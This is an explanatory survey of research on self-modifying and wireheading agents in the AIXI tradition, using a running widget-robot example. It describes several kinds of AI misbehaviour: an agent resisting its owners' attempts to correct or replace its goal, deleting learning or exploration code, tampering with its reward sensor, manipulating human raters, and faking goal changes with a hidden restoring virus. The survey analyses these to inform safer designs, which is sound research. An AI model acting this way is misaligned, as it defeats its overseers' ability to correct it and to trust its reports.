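The hedonistic agent evaluates each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. The ignorant agent uses its present utility function but doesn't recognize that changing its policy would change its actions. The realistic agent also uses its present function, but it predicts its later actions correctly. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent designed on the assumption that its actions can't affect it is typically ignorant, which suggests that AIXI would be ignorant if it could modify its own code.

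The robot's command gives each of them a different sum:

| Agent | Sets its utility to 1 | Leaves it alone | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 | 6 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 0.6 + 0 + 0 + … = 0.6 | 6 | Declines |

The robot works during the step in which it submits the command, so even the realistic agent counts 0.6 for that step. Later steps count as zero on the assumption that the rewritten robot idles, since it no longer has a reason to work. The ignorant agent's figures are equal because it expects to keep making widgets after either choice.

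### What the theorems prove

Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each agent. The hedonistic agent can do no better than rewriting its utility function to always return 1. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so no plan can be worth more than $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, and the rewrite reaches that limit whatever the agent does in the world. This holds even if the agent correctly predicts its later actions, because it still scores them by the later utility function.

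It is less clear what such an agent does next. Everitt and colleagues think that at worst it would care only about surviving to enjoy its score, but that it might instead not mind being shut down. They leave open the conditions for each outcome. If death has a value of 0, as Martin and colleagues found for AIXI, an agent that gets a utility of 1 at every step has a strong reason to stay alive.

The theorem shows that the ignorant agent assigns equal value to two policies that differ only in the successor they name at a single time step. The agent's beliefs and utility function do not depend on which modifications it has made, and it expects its current policy to choose every later action. The choice of successor therefore does not affect the value the agent calculates, so it has no reason to modify itself or to avoid doing so.

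The important theorem concerns the realistic agent. If the agent's initial policy is optimal by the realistic value function, then every policy it later adopts is also optimal by its original utility function, whatever percepts it receives.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the policy at some step is optimal, and consider a possible successor that would choose suboptimally after one particular percept. This successor does worse than the initial policy after that percept and at most as well after every other. Because the model requires the agent to give every possible percept a nonzero probability, selecting this successor is worth strictly less than selecting the initial policy, so an optimal policy won't select it. The next policy is therefore optimal too, and the same argument applies to each policy after it.

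Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by the utility it can expect under its original utility function. The realistic agent maximises exactly this, so they concede that its good performance is "nearly tautological". By induction, its successors also keep the original goal, however many there are.

The theorem still allows the agent to modify itself. For example, it may adopt faster code that makes the same choices. It may even adopt the constant utility function if its successor would keep making widgets as before. If the rewritten robot does so with probability $q$, the command is worth $0.6 + 5.4q$, which is below 6 unless $q$ is 1. Designers therefore don't need to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function. Such a penalty would need exceptions for harmless improvements.

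### Earlier versions of the result

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved a weaker proposition. His agent also chooses an action and a next policy together and judges both by its current utility function. He assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Under these conditions, the agent never changes its policy. A strictly better policy would have to do better after at least one possible observation, but the agent's current policy already picks the best action and next policy after every observation.

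Hibbard's result depends heavily on the rule that the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement. Under that rule, an ignorant robot that compares 6 with 6 would also stay as it is, and Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's statement holds for ignorant agents too. Hibbard shows that one optimal policy never modifies itself, while Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless modifications, even if it breaks ties at random. The second result is more useful for safety because a designer can't always choose which optimal policy the agent ends up with.

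Hibbard also addressed how an agent that never changes could come to predict the world better. A more accurate model of the world would not look better in forecasts made with the present model, so the agent has to find it by looking back at its history. The framework already does this whenever the agent updates its beliefs. Only changes to the utility function and the discount factor require a judgement about the future.

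Heinisch came at the question by imagining that the agent's utility function appears on a screen and that the screen may show different functions at different times. She compared three agents:

- Agent 1 maximises the function on the screen now and acts as if it would stay there.
- Agent 2 scores each step by the function on the screen at that step.
- Agent 3 scores the whole history by the function on the screen at the end.

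Agent 3 takes the Simpleton Gambit whenever somebody offers it, because the final function gives everything a perfect score. Agent 1 works towards opportunities that it predictably won't take once the screen has changed. That left Agent 2, and Heinisch invited readers to find its flaws. One reader replied that Agent 2 would try to get "big, easy utility functions" onto the screen. Heinisch agreed that it would probably accept the Gambit, depending on how long it had left and how much it stood to gain. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, Agent 1 is ignorant and the other two are kinds of hedonist.

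A small game from the same discussion shows what Agent 1 lacks. The agent moves twice, choosing A or B each time, and the screen changes between moves.

| Moves | Score by the original function | Score by the new function |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

Agent 1 opens with A, aiming for 10. After the change it prefers B, so it ends with −1 by its original function. An agent that foresaw the change would open with B, knowing that its later self would choose B again, and would get 1. That is the highest score it can get by the original function, because opening with A always leads to −1.

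This fourth agent is the realistic agent. The reader who proposed it described it as a set of agents, one for each utility function, that play a game with one another. It judges the future by its present utility function, even though it knows that its later choices will follow a different one, so it refuses the Simpleton Gambit. Heinisch first thought it was the same as Agent 2. After working through the formulas, she accepted that it was different and wrote that it was "not really AIXI anymore" but that she liked it.

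### What the realistic agent has to get right

Heinisch doubted that anything close to AIXI would foresee its own later choices. The one way she could imagine, and only as a "maybe", was for a simplified model of the agent to become one of the shortest programs that fit its history. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agent knows what each modification does.

Much depends on that assumption. Suppose someone offers the robot a patch that it can install while it works. If the patch is good, the robot will make widgets with probability 0.65 from the next step on, and if it is bad, the robot will never make another. With probability $p$ that the patch is good, installing it is worth

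$$0.6 + 0.9 \times 6.5\,p = 0.6 + 5.85\,p$$

which exceeds 6 when $p$ is above about 0.92. A realistic robot that puts $p$ at 0.95 when the truth is 0.5 will install the patch and has an even chance of ruining itself. In the theorem, the agent never has to make such an estimate. Everitt and colleagues name a general ability to learn the effects of self-modification as the next thing the theory needs. For a universal agent, that ability would depend on its prior.

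The guarantee also covers only histories that the agent's own choices can produce. A successor may behave absurdly after the robot pulls a certain lever, as long as the robot never chooses to pull it. Everitt and colleagues say this should never affect what the agent does. On real hardware, though, it could matter if a magnet near the processor made the arm pull the lever anyway.

Without a constant discount factor, an agent may have to rewrite itself to keep its goal. Suppose the robot gives the present step full weight and every later step half weight. If it spends the next step on maintenance, it loses an expected 0.6 of a widget in that step but raises its chance of making a widget from 0.6 to 0.8 in each of the five steps after that, an expected gain of one widget. At present, the robot values the loss at 0.3 and the gain at 0.5, so it favors maintenance. When the step arrives, the loss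 counts in full at 0.6 while the gain still counts as 0.5, so the robot would skip the maintenance. A realistic robot foresees this and has a reason to replace itself now with a version that will do the maintenance.

A commenter on Heinisch's post noticed that AIXI has a similar inconsistency if its horizon moves forward with time. At each step, AIXI assumes that its later plans will stop at its present horizon, but they extend past it.

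The gap that matters most for the widgets concerns the percepts. The realistic robot refuses to set its utility to 1 but still rewires its sensor, and its utility function remains "the latest reward", as the theorem guarantees. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a companion paper by Everitt and Hutter, shows formally that an agent with such a utility function has an incentive to tamper with the reward signal.

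Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, conclude that if an agent wireheads, its designers were wrong about its goal. Goal preservation makes this mistake harder to correct, because the agent protects the goal it has rather than the one they intended. One proposed remedy is to define the agent's utility over its model of the world instead of over its inputs.

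### Scoring the future with the current reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* applies the idea to agents that learn from a programmed reward function. Under current-reward-function optimisation, the agent predicts what each plan would lead to and scores the predictions with its current reward function. It ignores how an altered function would later score the same events.

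Suppose the program that turns sensor reports into rewards runs on a computer the robot can reach, and the robot can edit it in one step to return 1 every time. An ordinary reward maximiser values this edit at 9 and makes it. A robot that optimises the current reward function evaluates its predictions with the unedited program, which returns 0 for every step without a report. It values the edit at 0 if it expects to idle afterwards, and at 5.4 if it expects to go back to work, because it has lost a step. In both cases it prefers to keep making widgets, which it values at 6.

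For AIXI, editing that program was wireheading. In the new design, the agent judges plans by this program, so editing it would rewrite the agent's goal, which a realistic agent has reason not to do.

The design only works if the agent has a copy of the reward function that it can apply to imagined futures. AIXI only receives rewards, so it would have to infer the function behind them. The design also doesn't protect against false inputs, so the robot still values rewiring its sensor at 9. Designers can't assume that a learning algorithm follows the rule, since many algorithms reinforce whatever reward arrives.

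Current-reward-function optimisation also leaves open whether the agent foresees changes to its reward function. A robot that scores the future with its current function but ignores later edits is a kind of ignorant agent. It won't resist an edit by its owners, because it expects to go on as before. If it does foresee the edit, it has the same reason to prevent it as the realistic agent.

### When a new goal serves the old one

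An agent that judges a new goal by its old one may still adopt the new goal. According to Miller and colleagues, Omohundro allowed for three such cases: the agent might care directly about what its utility function looks like, need a lot of resources to store the function, or want to influence other agents who can see it.

These cases don't contradict the theorem for realistic agents, because each breaks one of its assumptions. One assumption is that the robot's percepts don't depend on how it has modified itself, but they do if other people can inspect its goal and treat the robot accordingly.

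Imagine a supplier who can fit the robot with a better tool, which would raise its chance of making a widget from 0.6 to 0.9. In return she wants the robot to spend one step in ten, picked at random, making gizmos for her. The robot has no reason to keep this promise once it has the tool. She knows that, so she refuses, and the robot stays at 6. But suppose it can rewrite its utility function where she can see it, so that breaking the promise would be very costly by the new function. If it does this during a step of work and gets the tool at the next step, it expects

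$$0.6 + 0.9 \times \frac{0.9 \times 0.9}{1 - 0.9} = 0.6 + 0.9 \times 8.1 \approx 7.9$$

By its original goal, the robot does better if it no longer has quite that goal.

Miller and colleagues give three conditions that are likely to account for most changes an agent makes to its own utility function: the agent expects to do better by its old utility function, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. They apply this to threats, bargaining and blackmail. An agent that visibly hates to give in is a poor target for blackmail. If two agents must agree on how to split \$100 or get nothing, one that would find any share below \$80 unbearable will probably get its \$80, although two such agents would get nothing.

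An agent that wants paperclips and expects to meet hostile agents later might make itself detest green paperclips. Its enemies would then produce green paperclips to hurt it, and these would count toward its original goal as much as any others.

Complete honesty is not always the best goal to adopt. In another example, the agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong goes away, one who knows it is weak destroys it, and one who can't tell only raids the fields. An agent known to be incapable of lying would tell the attacker if the castle were strong. The attacker would therefore take silence to mean the castle is weak, and the castle would be destroyed whenever it was weak, which is half the time. If the agent is known to lie, the attacker can't tell whether the castle is strong and only raids the fields.

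An agent may do better by pretending to change its goal than by changing it. If the widget robot could fool the supplier and spend every step on widgets, it would expect 0.6 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.7 instead of 7.9. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent might really change its goal but hide a virus near its code that later restores the old one. Other agents would look for such tricks, and so would the changed agent, which would no longer want its old goal back. This suspicion makes changing goals less useful for winning trust.

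A series of changes can go badly wrong even when each one passes the test. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips seals an alliance with one that wants thumbtacks by having both adopt a goal that values the two products equally. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its preferences. They agree, because under their shared goal the thumbtacks they can make in peace outweigh the lost paperclips. The first agent now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have guarded against this by building in a strong aversion to later changes that would be bad by its original goal, but the thumbtack agent would then have had less reason to trust it.

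In this story, the third agent comes as a surprise. A realistic universal agent would assign some probability to such a meeting in advance and treat it as a reason against the alliance, though it might still form the alliance.

Miller and colleagues expect an agent to keep its goal if it is by far the most powerful in its environment, and to make some concessions if a few other agents are also strong. In the most extreme case they imagine, many equally advanced agents compete for the resources they need to survive, with no agreement to limit the competition. An agent that gave slightly more weight to winning allies would have an advantage over the rest, so the survivors would end up with almost nothing left of their original goals.

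Miller and colleagues present these arguments as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. A more intelligent agent would find more of these opportunities, so its goal would depend partly on its intelligence. They accept a weaker version of the thesis, that nearly every such combination is possible in some environment. Their case consists of verbal arguments and small games, and the prediction about extreme competition relies on conditions that may never hold. The point about commitment is better supported, because the supplier example requires only a visible goal and a promise that the robot would otherwise break.

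### The price of a stable goal

A goal that the agent won't give up is useful only if it is the right one. Suppose the owners decide they want gizmos and start to replace the robot's utility function with one that counts them. If the robot lets them, it will finish the current step of work and then make no more widgets, for a value of 0.6. If it stops work for $n$ steps to keep them out and then goes back to making widgets, the value is $6 \times 0.9^n$. The robot will therefore give up as many as 21 steps of work to prevent the correction, or as many as 458 if the discount factor is 0.99.

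Everitt and colleagues list this resistance as a problem with realistic agents, although their model includes nobody who could change the agent from outside. The theorem shows only that the agent wouldn't choose a bad change for itself. The agent resists outside changes because its value function makes it willing to give something up to avoid a loss it can foresee. An ignorant robot would let its owners change it because it wouldn't foresee the effects. A hedonistic robot would welcome the change if gizmos were easier to make than widgets and resist it if they were harder.

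The agent may also resist changes its designers planned from the start. Some proposals have the agent begin with a rough utility function and replace it as it learns what people want. A realistic agent would rather modify itself to stop learning, since each replacement threatens its current goal. Exploration raises the same problem. Suppose the designers make the robot try something random on one step in twenty, so that it doesn't keep false beliefs about its workshop. If the robot expects those steps to produce nothing of value, exploring lowers the value of its work from 6 to 5.7, which gives it a reason to remove the exploration code.

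Learning causes trouble when it replaces the agent's utility function, and a designer can sometimes avoid this by putting the uncertainty inside the function. Miller and colleagues describe an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. This agent can settle the conjecture and change its behavior while keeping the same utility function. The owners of a robot could similarly build it to want widgets if they press a green button and gizmos if they press a blue one. The robot would then have no reason to rewrite its function when they changed their minds. But if it makes widgets with probability 0.6 and gizmos with probability 0.3, a future where the green button is pressed is worth 6 and one where the blue button is pressed is worth 3, so the robot has a reason to reach the buttons before its owners do.

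## Can the goal be about objects rather than inputs?

A robot that guards its utility function against every change will still rewire its sensor if that function scores sensor reports. Suppose the function scored widgets instead. Rewiring costs the robot a step of work and adds no widgets, so the best it can do afterwards is go back to its old rate of production:

0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4.

Working without rewiring is worth 6 and rewiring is worth at most 5.4, so the robot leaves the sensor alone. Rewiring may well be worth less than 5.4, because a robot with a jammed sensor can no longer tell when its work has failed and so may produce less.

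The arithmetic is easy. It is much harder to write a function that scores widgets for an agent that only ever receives percepts.

### The sceptical case

Hutter defined AIXI to maximise the sum of its rewards, which are part of its percepts, so its goal is about inputs rather than objects. The programs that represent possible environments affect the calculation only through the percepts they output. Two worlds that send the agent the same rewards therefore have the same value, whatever else happens in them. Heinisch pictured AIXI as maximising the height of some bars on a screen, without being able to connect the bars to any pattern in the world. If the bars rise whenever a man called Bob pushes a button, AIXI may do what Bob wants, but it may also threaten, deceive or replace him.

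Some sceptics doubt that any other function would help. One commenter on Heinisch's post argued, much as Welch did in the thread Tyler opened, that a machine has to compute its measure of success, whatever people call it, and will alter the computation if it can. On this view, engineers can prevent wireheading only by keeping the machine away from its own hardware or by keeping it too unintelligent to notice that it could alter the computation.

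Another commenter on Heinisch's post raised a separate problem, which is that a machine with a goal about the world has to tell real utility from apparent utility using only sensory data.

The argument about computed measures fails for an agent that scores its plans with its current function, as the realistic agent does. The problem of real and apparent utility is more serious, because an agent can score a predicted future by its widgets only if the prediction represents widgets.

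### Scoring whole histories

The observation-utility maximiser in Dewey's 2011 paper receives observations but no reward. Its designer instead supplies a utility function that scores the entire history of actions and observations.

This gives the designer of the widget robot more options. The function could award a point for each report that arrives before the robot has touched its sensor, and nothing for later reports. Working would still be worth 6, and rewiring would be worth 0. But the designer has to know beforehand which sequences of motor commands touch the sensor. Nobody could list these sequences for an agent that must cope with every computable workshop, since the same commands might rewire a sensor in one workshop and tighten a bolt in another.

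Dewey's other proposal, the value learner, starts with a pool of possible utility functions and learns which of them to use. According to the summary in *Value learners & wireheading*, the agent looks at every future history $h$ that an action $a$ could lead to. It weights each one by the chance of bringing it about and by the probabilities that the utility functions would have if it came about:

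$$\text{value of } a = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \text{past}, a)\, \sum_{u} P(u \mid h)\, u(h)$$

The same post describes a drone that brings someone a sandwich and can fly either to her workplace or to her home. Suppose the drone assigns probability 0.7 to the workplace being right, and a correct delivery counts as 1. Flying straight there is worth 0.7. Phoning her first takes a step, but the drone then knows where to go, so with the robot's discount factor this plan is worth 0.9. The drone therefore phones her, although nobody gave it a separate goal of finding things out.

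The weak point is $P(u \mid h)$, the rule for learning from experience. If the rule treats any voice that says "home" as evidence, the drone can play itself a recording of the word and then fly home. That plan is worth 0.9, the same as a real call, and would be worth more if her home were closer. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when agents that learn their values have this kind of motive to steer the learning. It also gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that has no such motive.

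Wyeth and Hutter treat utility functions over histories rigorously. Their version of AIXI accepts any continuous utility function and doesn't need rewards. A utility function is continuous if a long enough initial part of a history determines the history's utility to any desired accuracy. They prove that an optimal policy exists for every such function, but one may not exist for other functions. In their example, there is no discounting, and the agent receives 1 − 1/*t* if it first takes a certain action at step *t*. Acting at step 10 therefore gives 0.9, and acting at step 100 gives 0.99. No policy is optimal, because acting one step later is always better but never acting gives nothing.

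Wyeth and Hutter think a utility function that users can specify could be important for alignment. But their agent still scores sequences of actions and percepts, and the user has to say which sequences are good.

### Scoring events that the agent cannot see

Mennen (2012) complained in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* that AIXI would hack its input channel to observe good things instead of making them happen. He wanted an agent that could care about events it never observes. AIXI's hypotheses offer a way to do this because they are programs, and a program has a complete internal state at every moment, including any symbols on its tape that the agent will never see. Mennen therefore gave each program $q$ its own utility function $u_q$. If $q$ simulates a workshop, $u_q$ can count the widgets in the simulation, and the agent averages the counts across programs using AIXI's weights.

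One can always convert such a goal back into a goal about histories. For each history $h$, take the average of the functions $u_q$, weighted by how probable each program is after $h$:

$$u(h) = \sum_{q} P(q \mid h)\, u_q(h)$$

An agent that maximises the expected value of $u$ makes the same choices as Mennen's agent. So a function that takes only actions and percepts as input can still assign value to widgets, to the extent that the history contains evidence about them. After a history in which the robot rewired its sensor and then stood still, the probable programs contain no new widgets, so the score stays low however many reports of widgets come in. An agent can therefore have only sensory data to go on, as the sceptics rightly say, without settling for false data.

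Wyeth and Hutter's guarantee of an optimal policy assumes a continuous function, and the converted function may not be continuous. If evidence that the robot's first widget was a dummy could turn up at any time, no finite beginning of the history determines the score. An optimal policy may still exist, because continuity is sufficient for one but not necessary.

An example from the online debate about these proposals shows how designers can get the functions wrong. The designers give high scores to the actions and observations they associate with saving a damsel in distress. The agent discovers that it can produce those observations far more easily by saving a princess in a Super Mario game. The designers had pictured one way the observations might arise, while the agent considers all of them and takes the easiest. Separate functions for separate programs help because the designers can give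 the rescue a score of 0 in every program where it happens inside a video game.

A short proof from the same debate shows that a universal agent with suitable functions of this kind will not build a delusion box. Suppose an action builds a box in some environments and does something else in the rest. The designers identify every environment where it builds a box and set its utility there to 0. The agent then takes the action only if it does some good in the other environments that still look likely. The proof is correct, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption that the designers can identify these environments. There are infinitely many programs to sort, and nobody has a procedure that recognises a delusion box in an arbitrary program.

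### Scoring a learned model

Hibbard's model-based utility functions avoid the need to sort infinitely many programs. The agent learns a model of its environment from its history, and its utility function then scores the states of that model.

Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, describes how the agent picks the model. The candidates are programs that can use random numbers but must fix the length of every loop before it starts, so all of them halt. The agent does not average over them as AIXI does. It takes the single program that maximises

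$$P(h \mid q) \times 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that program $q$ gives to the observations so far. In Hibbard's example, a program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. The agent has observed 1, 0 and 1, so the program gives its history a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128.

Suppose a rival program is four bits longer and repeats the sequence 1, 0, 1 with certainty. Its score, after the penalty for the extra bits, is 1 × 2^−4 = 0.0625. This is below the shorter program's 0.128, so the agent keeps the shorter program. If the next three observations are again 1, 0 and 1, the shorter program's score falls to 0.128², or about 0.016, and the rival replaces it. The agent's new model contains a hidden three-step cycle that the old one lacked, and any utility function written for the old model has to make sense in the new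 one.

Suppose the widget robot has learned a good model of its workshop, in which one variable stands for widgets and another for the sensor's output. A utility function that depends on the widget variable gives the values from the start of this section, 6 for working and at most 5.4 for rewiring. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* calls Hibbard's argument on this point convincing, but its appendix shows how the same approach can fail. The sensor is also part of the world, so a utility function over states of the world can depend on the sensor variable, and an agent with that function will tamper with the sensor just as a reward maximiser would. Its goal is still about an external object, but that object is the sensor rather than the widgets its designers intended.

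The appendix proves that an agent has no motive to tamper if its utility function ignores every part of the state that describes how its sensors distort their input. To write such a function, someone has to separate those parts from the rest of the state in a model that the agent built for itself. Designers who wrote the model by hand would know which variable represents widgets, but a neural network may have no single variable that does.

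### Models that agree on every percept

Even a clearly labelled widget variable gets its value from a hypothesis. Suppose the workshop has two presses, and the sensor sends a report on 60% of steps whichever press is used. One press makes widgets, and the other makes hollow shells that the sensor can't distinguish from widgets. Two programs fit the robot's history, a 10-bit program in which the left press makes the widgets and a 12-bit program in which the right press does. Given their lengths, their probabilities are again 0.8 and 0.2.

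A robot that counts widgets values the left press at 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 and the right press at 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so it always uses the left press. Both programs predict the same percepts for everything the robot could do, so no experiment will change the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the longer program is true, the robot will never make a widget.

This doesn't prove that the robot's goal is about percepts, because a person with the same equipment would be stuck in the same way and would still want widgets. If we add a scale that can tell the two products apart, the robot and a reward maximiser behave differently. Weighing takes one step and tells the robot which press to use, so it is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. That is more than 4.8, so the robot weighs its products. A reward maximiser gets 6 from either press, so weighing would only lose it a step.

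A more damaging objection applies when none of the agent's programs describes the world correctly. Mennen's approach works if the agent has unlimited computation and lives in a computable world that does not contain it. A commenter in the debate pointed out that if the world is at least as complex as the agent, as it must be for an embedded agent, no program in the mixture is the true one. The mixture can still predict percepts at least as well as any computable method, because programs gain weight by predicting percepts, but they do not gain weight by being right about widgets, except where widgets affect percepts. The utility function therefore scores approximations that were selected for predicting percepts, and a maximiser will tend to choose plans whose value those approximations overstate.

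To rule this out, one would have to show that programs that predict percepts nearly correctly also assign nearly correct utilities. The two presses show that this doesn't hold for every utility function, and nobody has shown for which functions it does. This objection doesn't apply to AIXI's original goal, because the reward it maximises is part of what its programs have to predict.

### When a better model has no widgets in it

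A goal can also lose its meaning when the agent's model improves. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an agent's ontology is its model of what the world consists of. De Blanc imagined an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Until something translates the goal into the new terms, the agent cannot tell which states are good.

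AIXI never has an ontological crisis, because the set of possible percepts stays the same whatever it learns. De Blanc found this solution unsatisfactory. He argued that people who build agents care about changes in the world, and that a reward is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate.

He proposed a method of translation for models with a finite number of hidden states. Such a model specifies how each action changes the state and what the agent perceives in each state. De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ that takes every state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to several with different probabilities. If $U$ is the old utility function, the new one is

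$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U(s')$$

where $s$ is a state in the new model and $s'$ a state in the old one.

De Blanc judges a map from one model to the other by pairing it with a second map in the opposite direction and checking how well each model can stand in for the other. Translating a state of the new model into the old one, predicting the result of an action there and translating that result back should give an answer close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict similar percepts. De Blanc adds up the mismatches, using a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and has a computer search for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

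His test case is a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand on the rightmost one. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that there are five squares. In ten runs, the best map that the search found was the following:

| Square in the new model | Square in the old model |
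|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, each with a probability of about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The right end keeps its utility of 1 and every other square has a utility of 0, which is what most people would expect.

The corridor is an easy case, because the agent can see when it has reached the right end. If its goal had been to stand on the second square, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the new second square and about 0.5 to the third. It is hard to say whether those utilities are correct. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models.

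The method would also fail with the two presses. De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the labels of their states. Suppose the robot used to believe that the left press makes widgets and now believes that it makes shells, with the opposite change for the right press. The two models are identical apart from the labels, so the map will match the left press's product in one model with the left press's product in the other. The robot will go on making shells and count them as widgets.

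### Reward as evidence about the goal

Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning reduces the designers' work by bringing back the reward, which the agent treats as evidence about a true utility function $u^*$ that it doesn't know, rather than as something to maximise. Someone who knows $u^*$, such as a chess judge, looks at the state of the world $s$ and sends an inner reward $u^*(s)$. The agent receives an observed reward $r$, which may differ from $u^*(s)$ because the agent's sensor can distort the signal.

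The agent assigns a probability $B(r \mid s)$ to receiving reward $r$ in state $s$, and a probability $C(u)$ to $u$ being the true utility function. From $C(u)$ it can calculate $C(r \mid s)$, the probability that the true utility function gives state $s$ the value $r$. By assumption, $B(r \mid s)$ and $C(r \mid s)$ are equal as long as the sensor works properly. If the agent has fixed the sensor at 1 in state $s$, then $B(1 \mid s)$ is 1, but $C(1 \mid s)$ can be lower because the true utility function may not give that state a 1.

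Learning a utility function from the reward is not enough to prevent tampering. If the agent treats every reward $r$ as the state's true utility, it rules out all utility functions that assign the state a different value. The remaining functions all value the state at exactly $r$, so expected utility equals expected reward and the agent behaves like any other reward maximiser.

Everitt and Hutter give an example with a chess agent and two candidate functions. Both score a neutral position at 0. The first, which has probability 2/3, scores a loss at −1, and the second, which has probability 1/3, scores a loss at 1. The agent can lose on purpose and fix its sensor at 1. Only the second function is consistent with a reward of 1 for a loss, so the agent would become certain that losing is good. It therefore values this plan at 1 and the neutral position at 0, and decides to lose.

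The remedy is a restriction on the agent's actions. The agent may take an action only if, in every state $s$ that it considers possible afterwards,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s) \quad \text{for every reward } r$$

Everitt and Hutter prove that the value of any permitted action $a$ then reduces to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{u} C(u)\, u(s)$$

The observed reward no longer appears in the formula. When $B$ and $C$ agree, the agent's later beliefs about $u$, averaged over the rewards it might receive, equal its present beliefs. No permitted action can push those beliefs in a chosen direction on average, so the agent gains nothing by trying. This condition is closely related to Armstrong's principle of conservation of expected ethics. The agent can still learn from the reward it receives. In Everitt and Hutter's comparison, deciding to look in the fridge should not affect one's belief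 that there is milk in it, but seeing the milk should.

The chess agent is no longer allowed to lose and fix its sensor at 1. The new formula values a loss at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. The widget robot isn't allowed to rewire its sensor either, because it would be certain of the sensor's report from an empty bench but presumably gives little probability to its owners wanting an empty bench.

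Everitt and Hutter also tested the idea in a toy model with 20 states. Each state combined one of five inner states with one of four sensor settings: accurate, reversed in sign, fixed at −3 or fixed at 3. The model had seven possible rewards, from −3 to 3, and ten candidate utility functions, and the agent could move to any state. A reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor fixed at 3. The restricted agent first inferred $C(u)$ from $B$ with high precision, using two states known to have an accurate sensor. Under most parameter settings, the restriction then allowed it to choose only states with an accurate sensor.

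The experiment confirms that the algebra works, but it is a weak test of whether an agent could learn to respect the difference between reward and utility. The agent's beliefs $B$ came from a formula that already contained the effect of each sensor setting, and the experimenters picked the two accurate states for it.

The theorem has limits too, most of which Everitt and Hutter point out. It covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also removes the motive for tampering without forbidding all tampering. Both chess functions score the neutral position at 0, so an agent in that position may fix its sensor at 0 without breaking the rule. Everitt and Hutter assume that an agent won't do this without a reason. The candidates may also include functions that score the sensor's output. These fit every reward, genuine or not, so the evidence never counts against them.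 Everitt and Hutter suggest that giving such functions a small prior weight might keep them harmless.

Building an agent that maximises the simplified formula directly would not be a good way to avoid the restriction. If its $C(u)$ never changed, it would learn nothing about its goal. If its $C(u)$ changed with each reward, its goal would change slightly at every step, and like any realistic agent it would want to stop the changes. The restricted agent avoids this problem because it already evaluates each plan by the beliefs it will have after the reward arrives.

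### Agents that model their own values

Value reinforcement learning assumes that the judge's verdict is sound and only the sensor can go wrong. Hibbard's 2015 paper considers an agent that leaves the sensor alone and changes the human judges to make them easier to please.

He builds his solution on what he calls a self-modelling agent. An agent with limited computing power can't simulate what it would do with more, so it can't calculate what an upgrade is worth. Hibbard's agent learns such values from its own record. It goes back over its history and calculates how much value followed each step, scaled up to allow for the shortness of the record. If the widget robot's first three steps brought 1, 0 and 1, the value from the first step onwards is

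$$\frac{1 + 0 + 0.81}{1 - 0.9^3} = \frac{1.81}{0.271} \approx 6.7$$

which is not far from the expected value of 6. The agent adds these figures to its history as though it had observed them, and learns a single program that predicts observations and values together. It then takes the action for which the program predicts the highest value.

The agent looks ahead only to its next action, so it doesn't need to assume anything about its own future form. Hibbard compares this with chess programs, whose playing strength depends on search depth in a roughly known way, so one can predict how well a program that searches deeper will play before building it.

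To calculate utility, the agent uses its model to simulate people, who imagine a possible state of the world and rate it. The designer has to decide whose ratings count. If the agent uses people as they are at each new step, it can follow changes in human values, but it also gains by altering people. If it uses people as they were at one fixed moment, and its program occasionally moves that moment forward, it has a reason to delete the code that updates it.

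Hibbard lets the agent use people's latest values, but assigns a value of 0 to any action that raised the ratings by changing the raters. To find such actions, the agent has the same events rated twice, by people as they were just before the action and by people as they were at some later step. The difference shows how much the action changed their standards. Hibbard offers three possible tests:

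- The difference is never above 0 at any later step.
- The differences add up to 0 or less.
- The differences add up to 0 or less when later steps count for more.

Suppose an action lowers the ratings by 0.3 at the first step and raises them by 0.2 at the second. The action fails the strictest test and the weighted sum, which is −0.3 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.1, but passes the simple sum, which is −0.1. Hibbard does not choose between the tests. All of them would penalise some changes that people might welcome. For example, music lessons that teach someone to enjoy a concert raise her rating of the same concert, so the agent would record the lessons' value as 0.
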